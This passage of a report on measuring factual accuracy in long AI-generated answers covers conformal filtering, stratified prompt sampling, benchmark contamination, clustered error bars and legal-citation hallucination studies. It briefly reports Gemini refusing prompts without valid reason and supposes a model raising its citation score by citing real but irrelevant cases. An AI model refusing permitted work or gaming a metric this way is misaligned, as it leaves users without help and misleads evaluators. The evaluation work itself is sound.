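Filtering can remove a much larger share of claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, filtered answers from systems that search several times before answering. They scored each claim by its similarity to the retrieved documents, not by sampling. With a target of 95%, 95.8% to 97.2% of answers met the standard, depending on the model and the questions. But only 4% to 31% of claims remained, and 49% to 90% of answers had no claims left.

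An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini on questions from Google users, 96.4% of answers met the standard, but only 9.7% had any content. Rehman and Yeh report that 72% of the non-empty answers were fully supported, averaging over repeated splits of the data. Pooling the splits gives about 63%. More than a quarter of the non-empty answers therefore contained unsupported claims, despite the 95% target.

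Part of this loss comes from having few labeled examples. Rehman and Yeh used 30 questions for calibration, and 31 × 0.95 rounds up to 30, so the procedure takes the highest of the 30 cutoffs. One question with a confident error can therefore leave most of the other answers empty. With 300 labeled questions, the procedure would take the 286th lowest cutoff, and the 14 highest would not affect the result.

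*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) aims for guarantees that hold for individual prompts rather than on average, which takes more data. The experiments used 300 generated answers in each of eight categories, such as biographies, cities and inventions, divided among training, calibration and testing. Using GPT-4o to label the claims makes this scale affordable, but the guarantee then covers agreement with GPT-4o's labels, some of which may be wrong.

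## Choosing prompts and estimating uncertainty

The guarantee from conformal prediction covers only prompts like those used to set the cutoff. Precision, F1@K and the error-free rate likewise describe a model's answers only to the population of prompts that the test prompts represent. The same model can score 95% on one population and 60% on another.

Sometimes an evaluator only wants to know how a model does on one fixed list of questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, calls this "benchmark accuracy" and calls performance on the wider set of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Anyone choosing a model for future work needs generalized accuracy, which has a wider margin of error because another list drawn from the same set would give a somewhat different score.

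### Dividing the prompts into strata

The evaluator defines the population of requests by writing down who will use the model, what they will ask for, how long a response they will request, and whether the model can search the web. A log of real requests is the best guide. The evaluator then divides the requests into groups, called strata, by the features that most affect error rates: topic, obscurity of the subject, and requested length. Each stratum's weight is its share of expected use.

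Suppose a publisher wants a model to write notes about people, and a test gives these results.

| Stratum | Requests per 100 | Claims per answer | Precision | Wrong claims per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known person, short | 60 | 12 | 98% | 14 |
| Well-known person, long | 25 | 60 | 96% | 60 |
| Obscure person, short | 10 | 12 | 90% | 12 |
| Obscure person, long | 5 | 60 | 62% | 114 |

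Precision averages 95% across answers, but in long notes about obscure people, such as Ilse Varga, 38% of claims are wrong. These notes make up 5% of the requests but contain 57% of the wrong claims.

The average also depends on the weights. If long notes about obscure people rose to 15% of requests, replacing short notes about well-known people, precision would fall to 91% with no change in the model. With equal weights, it would be 86.5%. FastFact-Bench, which Wang and colleagues used in testing ElementCheck, takes 80 prompts from each of five sources, including biographies and requests for advice. This makes the sources easy to compare, but the overall average is unlikely to match anyone's actual use.

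A random sample of 200 of the publisher's requests would include only about ten long notes about obscure people. If precision in that stratum has a standard deviation of 20 points from one answer to the next, ten notes give a margin of error of about ±12 points. Testing 50 prompts from each stratum cuts that to about ±6. The evaluator then restores the real proportions when combining the results:

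> overall precision = sum over strata of (weight × precision)
>
> standard error = √[sum over strata of (weight² × variance between answers ÷ prompts tested)]

### LongFact, FactBench and FACTORY

Public prompt sets save work, but they represent very different populations. LongFact, from *Long-form factuality in large language models*, contains 2,280 prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics.

Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *FactBench* from a million conversations between real users and chatbots. They dropped the 48.5% of cleaned prompts that fit no topic cluster, kept clear requests whose answers a web search could check, and chose the 1,000 that models of the time answered worst. These prompts aren't a representative sample of what people type, because the selection removed unusual requests and favored ones that older models got wrong.

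*FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) had models write questions from Wikipedia titles and kept those on which Llama models scored below 60% precision. Then 39 annotators spent about five minutes on each question, checking that it was factual, unambiguous, answerable from public sources and unlikely to have a different answer next year. They rejected or edited about 20%, which left 10,156 prompts. On a hard subset of 421 prompts, Claude and GPT models had a precision of around 50%.

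The researchers then gave six models from 2024 and 2025 the prompts from all three sets, along with retrieved passages. For each combination of model and prompt set, people judged the claims in 100 sentences.

| Prompt set | Prompts in the set | Typical precision |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 2,280 | over 90% |
| FactBench, hard tier | 532 | about 85% |
| FACTORY | 10,156 | about 75% |
| FACTORY, hard subset | 421 | about 60% |

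With 100 sentences, the margin of error for one model can reach eight or nine points, so a small gap between models is weak evidence of a real difference. The 30-point gap between LongFact and the hard subset is far too large to be due to chance.

Part of the difference in precision comes from flawed prompts rather than difficulty. LongFact includes "Who is Emilia Chico?", about someone with no public profile, and a question about the role of the United States in a treaty signed in 1494, before the country existed. In FactBench's hard tier, 16% of prompts contain words such as "best" or "top", which often ask for an opinion. A verifier finds little evidence for opinions, so prompts that ask for them lower precision without testing what a model knows.

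On FACTORY's hard subset, scores for Claude and GPT models are probably too low compared with Gemini's or DeepSeek's. Some prompts are in the subset only because Claude and GPT models happened to do badly on them, and models from both families were among the six tested. The full set may lower Llama models' scores in the same way.

OpenAI's figures for gpt-5-thinking, a newer model, vary just as much with the prompts. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows errors in 0.7% to 0.8% of claims on LongFact and 1.0% on biographies, compared with the 4.5% reported earlier for real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI used different graders for the public prompts and the conversations, so the prompts explain only part of the gap. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows 1.1% to 1.4% on LongFact but 3.7% on biographies, so testing only on LongFact would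 understate how much web search reduces the model's errors.

Leaving refused prompts out of the score also changes the population, because each model is then tested on a slightly different set of prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined almost 10% of FactBench's hard prompts, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found no valid reason for a quarter of its refusals. Evaluators can avoid this mismatch by also comparing models on only the prompts that all of them answered.

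### Prompts that leak into training data

Once a prompt set is public, it can end up in training data. LongFact has no answer key to memorize, but a developer can still train a model on its prompts, or on the same topics, using the same kind of verifier that the test uses. The model's score then rises more on those prompts than on the requests they are meant to represent.

Measuring the effect of recall on scores requires comparing similar prompts, because old and new prompts also differ in subject. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* compared fact-checks that models could recall with others from the same sources and period, and found that recall can inflate scores significantly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that contamination worsened sharply within a month and now affects base models, which have had only their initial training.

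The usual defense against leakage is to keep most prompts private. NIST is starting a program that tests models on data their developers never see, beginning with image analysis. An evaluator with a public set can write new prompts by the same method, in the same strata, and test models on both sets. If one model does clearly better on the public prompts and other models don't, leakage is a likely reason. Planned updates to FactBench would add new prompts from real conversations, which limits leakage but also changes the population, so evaluators have to rerun older models on the new version before comparing scores.

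### Prompts, wordings and repeated runs

A score can change because the evaluator chose other prompts, worded the same prompts differently, or ran them again. The clearest evidence on the effects of rewording and rerunning comes from short questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They ran each question six times on 18 models and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

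The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but got only 86% of families of related questions fully right, on average. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% for one try, 97.5% for four tries at the same question, and 92.4% for the whole family. Almost all of its shortfall came from switching to related questions, so repeating one question would have missed it. Other models were less stable. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got wrong.

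Some of these variants change a name or a detail of the picture, and therefore the right answer, rather than only rewording the question. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the figures don't describe everyday use.

The all-correct standard is too strict for long texts. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a thirty-claim answer is free of errors 74% of the time, and 16 such answers are all free of errors less than 1% of the time. It is more useful to measure how much precision varies across prompt wordings and runs, and which claims change. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) comes closer to this. It tested a small Qwen model on original and paraphrased questions, some needing long answers, and found that average accuracy barely changed, though an average can stay the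 same while some answers get better and others worse.

If an evaluator uses *n* prompts, *w* wordings of each and *r* runs of each wording, the three kinds of variation combine like this:

> variance of average precision = V(prompts) ÷ *n* + V(wordings) ÷ (*n* × *w*) + V(runs) ÷ (*n* × *w* × *r*)

Suppose the standard deviations are 9 points between prompts, 3 between wordings and 5 between runs. With 100 answers, the standard error of the average is 1.1 points if each answers a different prompt, and 1.4 points if there are two answers to each of 50 prompts. New prompts therefore reduce the standard error more than repeats do. Repeats are useful when prompts are scarce, or when the evaluator wants to know how much answers to the same prompt vary.

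The formula assumes that each prompt has its own wordings. If every prompt uses one template, such as "Write a biography of" followed by a name, adding prompts can't average out the effect of the template. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that adding prompts can't average out the effect of the model that judges the answers either. In a safety test with three judges, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Leaving out such sources of variance made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two of Messing's applications. A small pilot with two or three templates and verifiers shows which of these two choices matters.

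In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against making the model always choose the most probable token, even though this would remove most variation between runs. Doing so changes the behavior being tested, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the variation between questions.

### Why 3,000 claims can count as 770

Because errors cluster, claims in one answer aren't independent. The verifier can add to the clustering, since it may reject everything about a person if it finds no page about them. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the correlation between the labels of two claims from the same answer. With *n* answers of *m* claims each:

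> effective number of claims = *n* × *m* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

With 100 prompts, 30 claims per prompt and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is 3,000 ÷ 3.9, or about 770 claims. The standard error is √3.9 times, or nearly twice, what it would be if the claims were independent. The table assumes a precision of 90%.

| ρ | Effective number of claims | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | ±1.1 points |
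| 0.05 | 1,224 | ±1.7 points |
| 0.1 | 769 | ±2.1 points |
| 0.3 | 309 | ±3.3 points |

Longer answers add very little to the effective number of claims. With 100 prompts, 30 claims per answer and a ρ of 0.1, the effective number is 769. Doubling the claims per answer raises it to 870, while doubling the prompts raises it to 1,538. With 100 prompts and the same ρ, it stays below 1,000 however long the answers are.

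An evaluator doesn't need to know ρ to get the standard error right. Miller gives a formula for clustered data, which for precision becomes:

> standard error = √[sum over answers of (supported claims − *p* × claims)²] ÷ total claims

Here *p* is the overall precision. If *p* is 90%, we expect 27 of an answer's 30 claims to be supported. If only 21 are, the answer is 6 short and adds 6², or 36, to the sum. On three tests with grouped questions, Miller's clustered standard errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times the ordinary ones.

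The cluster bootstrap, which the study of AI reviewers applied to whole papers, gives a margin of error for any score, including F1@K. To apply it to prompts, a program draws a new sample of prompts with replacement, keeps each prompt's claims together, and recalculates the score. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores is the 95% confidence interval. The program also keeps different wordings and runs of the same prompt together because, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes, paraphrases of one question aren't independent. In a stratified test, the program draws prompts separately within each stratum.

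### How many prompts a comparison needs

Two models should answer the same prompts, because both will usually do worse on the obscure ones. The evaluator subtracts one model's precision from the other's on each prompt and calculates the standard error of these differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% threshold, the test needs:

> number of prompts = 7.85 × variance of the differences ÷ δ²

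The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. In the example with 30 claims per answer and a ρ of 0.1, precision varies between answers with a standard deviation of 10.8 points. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the differences between them have the same standard deviation.

| True difference in precision | Same prompts for both models | Different prompts for each model |
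|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 37 | 74 each |
| 3 points | 103 | 205 each |
| 2 points | 230 | 460 each |
| 1 point | 919 | 1,837 each |

Detecting a three-point difference requires 205 different prompts per model. Treating the claims in each answer as independent would give 53, about a quarter of that. For questions with a single answer, Miller's example requires 969 prompts to detect the same difference. Long answers require fewer prompts because each answer's score averages many claims, but each takes more work to check.

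Averaging several runs per prompt can help more when comparing two models than when scoring one, because pairing their scores by prompt removes much of the variation between prompts but not the variation between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that, on a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. The benefit for long factual texts depends on how much their precision varies between runs.

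A paired comparison under the same conditions also cancels out changes that affect both models. Forlini reports that when OpenAI's published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra dropped from 4.2% to 2%, the rate for its predecessor dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. Both rates fell by more than two percentage points, but the gap between them only narrowed from 8.0 to 7.4 points.

Comparing many models makes some seem better than others by chance. Ten models make 45 pairs, and at the 5% significance threshold about two pairs would seem to differ even if all ten models were equally good. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, corrects for this and also handles clustered errors and sample sizes.

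### When a test finds no errors

The cluster bootstrap fails if every claim in the test is supported, because every redrawn sample also scores 100%. If *n* independent answers contain no errors, a simple 95% upper bound on the share of answers with an error is about 3 ÷ *n*. A hundred error-free answers are therefore compatible with an error in up to 3% of answers. Kelly and colleagues used a slightly more cautious method for models that solved all 136 families at least once, and got a lower bound of 97.3% instead of 100%.

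When a sample contains no errors, it is safer to count answers than claims, because the sample gives no information about ρ, the correlation between errors in the same answer. Treating 3,000 claims as independent would give a much stronger result, an upper bound of 0.1% (3 ÷ 3,000) on the error rate, but a ρ of 0.1 would raise that bound to about 0.4%. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers contain an error takes 299 answers without errors.

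The verifier can also miss errors. If it catches 85% of the answers that contain one, the bound for 100 answers rises from 3% to about 3.5%. The bound also applies only to the whole mix of prompts. If only five of the 100 answers are long notes about obscure people, the test can't rule out errors in as many as 45% of such notes.

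## How often legal answers cite false authority

Legal writing suits claim-level evaluation because most statements about the law in a brief or memo cite a source that a reader can look up. False citations also have direct consequences. In 2023, a New York lawyer faced court sanctions for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

### Precedents, citations and holdings

In the United States and other common-law countries, courts follow earlier decisions, called precedents. A US Supreme Court decision on federal law binds every lower court, while a decision by a regional court of appeals binds only the federal courts in its region. A later decision can overrule an earlier one, which then no longer counts as law on that point.

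A citation identifies a court decision and gives its location. In "Obergefell v. Hodges, 576 U.S. 644 (2015)", the names are the two sides, and "576 U.S. 644" means that the decision starts on page 644 of volume 576 of the *U.S. Reports*. The holding is the legal rule on which the court decided the case, here that the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. A decision also describes the facts and each side's arguments, which are not law.

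Looking up the volume and page of an invented case (a fabrication) usually exposes it, because the reader finds either nothing or a different case. If an answer misdescribes a real case (misgrounding), the reader will find the case but must read the decision closely to spot the error. For example, Westlaw's research tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of its holding. If a later court has overruled a case, reading the decision won't reveal that. *Hallucination-Free?*, the study that reports the *Robers* error, describes such mistakes as potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to notice.

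### Questions about 15,000 federal cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models about real cases, with 5,000 each from the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. They drew the cases evenly across years and, for the lower courts, across regions or states. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, answered from memory. They are now obsolete, so their error rates are of historical interest, but the study's design is still useful for showing what such rates depend on.

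The study used 14 kinds of questions. For nine of them, such as who wrote an opinion, the researchers checked the answers against legal databases. The models hallucinated on between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of these questions.

The other five questions, such as what a case held, had no ready answer key. The researchers asked each one twice, with random sampling, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. When GPT-4 itself answered questions about the holdings of 100 Supreme Court cases, its two answers contradicted each other 60% of the time.

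Dahl and colleagues treat this 60% as a lower bound on the hallucination rate, since contradictory answers can't both be right. But one of the two may be right, so the result only shows that at least 30% of the individual answers were wrong. The real rate was probably much higher than that, because the method misses any mistake that a model repeats. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) checked 300 of the study's answers about holdings by hand and confirmed only 42 as correct, though the 300 may not be a random sample.

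The table shows GPT-4's error rates on six of the questions with known answers, when the prompt included three worked examples.

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is a quotation from it? | 85% | 64% | 74% |
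| What is a case that it cites? | 83% | 96% | 93% |

Dahl and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more about lower courts. For GPT-4, that pattern appears only because of the second row. The prompt for that question included the citation, and "U.S." in a citation identifies the Supreme Court, while the series for district court decisions covers 94 courts. Without that row, GPT-4's average error rate is 67% for the Supreme Court, 63% for the courts of appeals and 58% for the district courts, which is the opposite order. The other three models still do best on the Supreme Court when the row is excluded, but they do about equally well on the two lower levels.

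Two other rows should also be read with care. Every case in the first row was real, so a model that always answers yes would make no errors. GPT-3.5's error rate on this question was at most 3%, partly because the models tended to answer yes about any case.

The study counts refusals as free of hallucination, which affects the row on quotations. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's error rate on lower-court quotations was only 0.1%. It is unlikely to have memorized thousands of little-known opinions, so it probably declined to quote them. With examples, it seems to have attempted the quotations, and the error rate rose to between 64% and 74%.

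### Well-known cases and local law

Error rates depended more clearly on how prominent a case was than on the level of the court. Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court cases by how central they are in the network of citations between cases. For three of the four models, errors fell sharply among roughly the most central tenth. Similarly, the precision of biographies falls as the people become more obscure. Errors were most common for the oldest and newest Supreme Court cases.

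However, the models didn't always do better on cases from more influential courts. Among the courts of appeals, they did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential.

Hallucination rates also vary by location outside the federal courts. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a 2025 study, *Place Matters*, that gave models the same legal scenarios set in different cities. The hallucination rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. It reached 100% for one local Australian law on residential tenancies.

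The models also tended to accept false premises, which is a risk for people who don't know the law well enough to ask the right question. When Dahl and colleagues asked about dissents that the named Supreme Court justices had never written, GPT-4 supplied the requested information 69% of the time. Llama 2 never did, but this was often because it wrongly denied that the case or justice existed.

### Commercial research tools

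Legal publishers sell tools that search a database of cases and statutes, then pass the results to a model that writes the answer. *Hallucination-Free?* tested three of these tools in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. It also tested GPT-4 without search for comparison.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular place or time, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. They registered the questions publicly before running the tests, so they couldn't choose questions that made the tools look bad.

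People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand for correctness, then checked whether each correct answer's sources supported it. The study illustrates this grading with the question of whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| Answer | Correctness | Support | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | correct | grounded | accurate |
| Yes, with no citation | correct | ungrounded | incomplete |
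| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | correct | misgrounded | hallucination |
| No | incorrect | not graded | hallucination |
| A refusal to answer | refusal | not graded | incomplete |

A lawyer who copied the third answer into a brief would state the law correctly but cite a case that doesn't support the point.

A grader who hadn't seen the first labels regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them. The results were as follows.

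| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate was as low as Lexis+ AI's, but mainly because so many of its answers were incomplete. Among the rest, close to half contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw and about a fifth for Lexis+ AI when their incomplete answers are also excluded.

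These rates are per response, so longer answers have more chances to contain an error. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and kept the same chance of an error per word, its rate would have risen from 17% to about 26%. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools.

The causes of the errors also differed. Poor search results contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. Westlaw's most common problem was faulty reasoning, which contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. This often happened after the search had found relevant documents. In one answer, Westlaw presented a company's announcement about its own policy as the court's ruling.

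### The vendors' objections

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". After the tests, it released a second version of its tool and explained that it was promising real links rather than perfect answers. A tool meets that standard if every link leads to a real document, regardless of its content. Lexis+ AI met it when asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, because it cited a real case that another judge had decided.

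Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to its main Westlaw tool three times and granted it only after they had released their first results. The company now offers a newer product, CoCounsel Legal. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), a Thomson Reuters vice president argues that tests should reflect the work lawyers do, and describes an evaluation in which experienced attorneys reviewed the product's performance on 50 complex tasks.

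This demand is fair, since the 202 questions were deliberately hard and the researchers don't present their rates as estimates for everyday use. But the 50 tasks come from the company's own benchmark, and *Hallucination-Free?* notes that vendors' evaluations of facial recognition and hiring software failed to identify serious problems.

The study showed that searching a legal database did not eliminate hallucinations. The hallucination rates it found, 17% to 33%, are for products from spring 2024, not the versions on sale now.

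### A comparison with lawyers

An error rate is easier to judge alongside the rate for people doing the same work. *VLAIR* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compared ChatGPT and three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with lawyers.

Law firms contributed 200 questions with model answers. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and suitability for a client 10%.

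The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) gives accuracy scores of 79% to 81% for the products and 71% for the lawyers. ChatGPT, which could search the web, was as accurate as the specialized products, but its sources scored six points lower on average. Scores were an average of 14 points lower on questions about the law of more than one jurisdiction.

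The lawyers may have scored lower partly because their answers were shorter. Vals AI notes that these answers may have left out elements of the reference answers, and that the lawyers received fewer zero scores than the AI products.

The report's margins are inconsistent. Vals AI reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of nine points where they won. Those figures imply that the products led by at least 21 points overall, but their actual lead was five to nine. Vals AI must have calculated some of these figures on a different basis, so the overall scores are safer to use.

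Graders gave partial credit, and an answer could lose points for being incomplete, so an accuracy score of 80% also doesn't mean that 20% of the answers contained false authority. The report has no separate count of invented or misdescribed cases, so its results can't be compared directly with those of *Hallucination-Free?*.

The choice of products also limits the comparison. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part but then didn't want its results published. If vendors withdraw mainly after poor results, the published scores will be better than those of legal AI products in general.

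### False citations in drafted documents

People also ask ordinary chatbots to draft whole legal documents. Liu and colleagues wrote 92 prompts asking for documents like those in which courts had found false citations. They gave the prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each formerly the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database.

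They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name belonged to a different case from the volume and page. For example, one document cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

The rate fell from about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Comparing a later model with the best of several earlier ones exaggerates the increase somewhat, but chance is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. Citing more obscure cases doesn't seem to explain it either, because the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases. The experiment doesn't establish what caused the increase.

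These rates are per citation, so the share of documents with at least one false citation is higher. If each model answered each prompt once, the average document had about 11 citations. If errors are independent, a document of that length would contain at least one false citation 13% of the time at the GPT-4o rate and 53% at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also write more citations per document, which raises the risk further and gives readers more to check.

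All these rates are lower bounds on false authority, because the test doesn't check what a cited case says. An answer would pass if it cited a real case for the opposite of its holding, as Westlaw's did with *Robers*. A model could improve its score by replacing invented cases with real but irrelevant ones.

GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model, and the rise after GPT-4o is a reason not to assume that newer models do better. The HalluHard benchmark described earlier tested the slightly newer GPT-5.2, but its overall rate combines law with three other fields.

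### Recalling citations without search

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on recalling case law from memory. It turned 1,000 recent US court decisions into questions a lawyer might ask, and compared the citations in each answer with those in the original decision. One question concerns a passenger in New Jersey whom police charged after searching a car without a warrant.

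Scores combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80. The specialized legal model SaulLM-54B scored 3.77, so training on legal text didn't solve the problem.

A score of 6.80 doesn't mean that 93% of the citations were false. The test counts any citation outside the original decision's list as a miss, whether it is invented, a garbled reference to a real case, a real but irrelevant case, or a real case that would help the client. A high score was also difficult because the New Jersey decision cites more than a dozen cases and the models' answers were limited to 400 tokens.

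The benchmark's "misleading answer rate" has the same problem. It measures the share of low-scoring answers that named a specific case or citation instead of admitting uncertainty, and it exceeded 94% for 20 of the 21 models. The models therefore rarely abstained when they failed, but an answer listing real and useful cases could also count as misleading.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues told three small models not to guess if they were unsure of a citation. The misleading answer rate fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 98% for Mistral 7B. The instruction made some models abstain more often, but the share of correct citations stayed near zero for all three.

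Models scored much higher, between 67 and 96, when they had to judge whether a given case was the right one to cite. The way the questions were written probably explains part of the difference. In the paper's example, the model reads a discussion of a named Utah probate case and then has to say whether a Kansas hospital case supports the same point. A model could notice the mismatch without knowing either case.

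### Counting court filings

According to Vals AI, by October 2025 there were more than 370 reported cases worldwide of legal practitioners using AI to prepare submissions with false citations or incorrect legal analysis. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations by combining their own research with other public collections. The two counts use different definitions, so the gap between them doesn't measure growth, though Liu and colleagues report a steady increase within their own data.

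We can't calculate an error rate from either count, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or how many false citations courts missed.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Share with a false citation | 5% | 2.5% |
| Share of those that someone detects and reports | 20% | 40% |
| Known cases | 100 | 400 |

The number of known cases quadruples even though the error rate halves. Wider use and closer attention from judges could both produce an increase like this.

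The counts also reflect what people do with a model's draft. A false citation reaches the court only if the person filing the document fails to remove it, and some lawyers have told judges that they didn't have time to check. Some false citations may not come from AI. Liu and colleagues mention a made-up citation that a court discussed in 2009.

To estimate how often filings contain false authority, researchers would have to draw a random sample of all filings and check every citation in it, including whether each case supports the point it is cited for. That would measure the combined reliability of the models and the people who use them. To measure the models alone, researchers have to check the models' drafts before anyone corrects them, as Liu and colleagues did.

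## Checking legal citations automatically

A program can catch most invented cases by looking them up. A citation to a real case can still be wrong in several ways, most of which a lookup alone won't catch.

| Check | Example of a failure | What the check takes |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | a reference to "Cal. Rptr. 4th", a series nobody publishes | a lookup |
| The name matches the reference | "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338", where the case on that page is *Cinel v. Connick* | a lookup and a comparison of names |
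| The page is right | citing page 511 for a point on page 514 | reading the page in a copy with official page numbers |
| The quotation is exact | "resides within those exclusions" for "falls within those carve-outs" | searching the text of the decision |
| The case supports the point | citing a decision for a rule on defamation that it doesn't contain | reading the decision |
| The case is still good law | relying on *House v. Mayo*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 1998 | reading later decisions |

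The first five kinds of error come from a taxonomy in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, which Liu, Stammbach and Henderson based on errors in real court filings. The first is a fabrication and the fifth is misgrounding. They point out that a database lookup can identify only the first two kinds, while the other three require the text of the decision.

### What a lookup can settle

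Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a free service that searches the 18 million citations in CourtListener. Given a block of text, the service reports whether each citation matches one case, several cases or none, or names an unknown series. For example, "1 H. 150" matches two cases, because "H." can stand for series from Ohio, Hawaii or New York. The service skips statutes and short forms such as "id.", which means the source just cited.

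A "not found" result doesn't prove that a case is invented. LawNext (2025) tried a checker that relies on CourtListener and got the same message for made-up cases as for real ones that had only a Westlaw number. The checker also rejected real cases because the brief abbreviated their names.

Some of these gaps come from the way courts publish. CourtListener copies new decisions from court websites, but most get their official volume and page numbers only later, when a publisher prints them in a book (Palin, 2026, *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*). CourtListener's scanned books from Harvard end in 2018, and Free Law Project is now scanning the later ones.

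Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener for 27,949 citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They did not find 2,854 of them, mostly citations with Westlaw or Lexis numbers. A program that counted every missing citation as false would report a 10% error rate for these briefs, even if every citation were correct.

### When the error rate measures the database

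*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured how far gaps like these can distort a comparison of models. Ovcharov asked four models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and checked every legal code article they cited against a citation graph, a network that links court decisions to the articles they cite. An article counted as real if at least one decision in the graph cited it. Each answer's score was the share of its citations that counted as real, and each model's score was the average over its answers that cited anything.

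Ovcharov scored the same 400 answers against two versions of the graph. The sparse one, from May 2026, had about 467,000 citation records. The dense one, from the same national registry about ten weeks later, had 331 million.

| Model | Apparent false citations, sparse graph | Apparent false citations, dense graph | Citations missing from the dense graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 0.3% | 1 of 483 |
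| Mistral Pixtral Large | 17.7% | 0.2% | 1 of 424 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 17.8% | 0.1% | 1 of 386 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 20.9% | 1.1% | 1 of 361 |

The sparse graph lacked articles that courts rarely cite. If the graph contains a random share *p* of all citation records, an article that courts have cited *k* times is in it with this probability:

> chance that the article is in the graph = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

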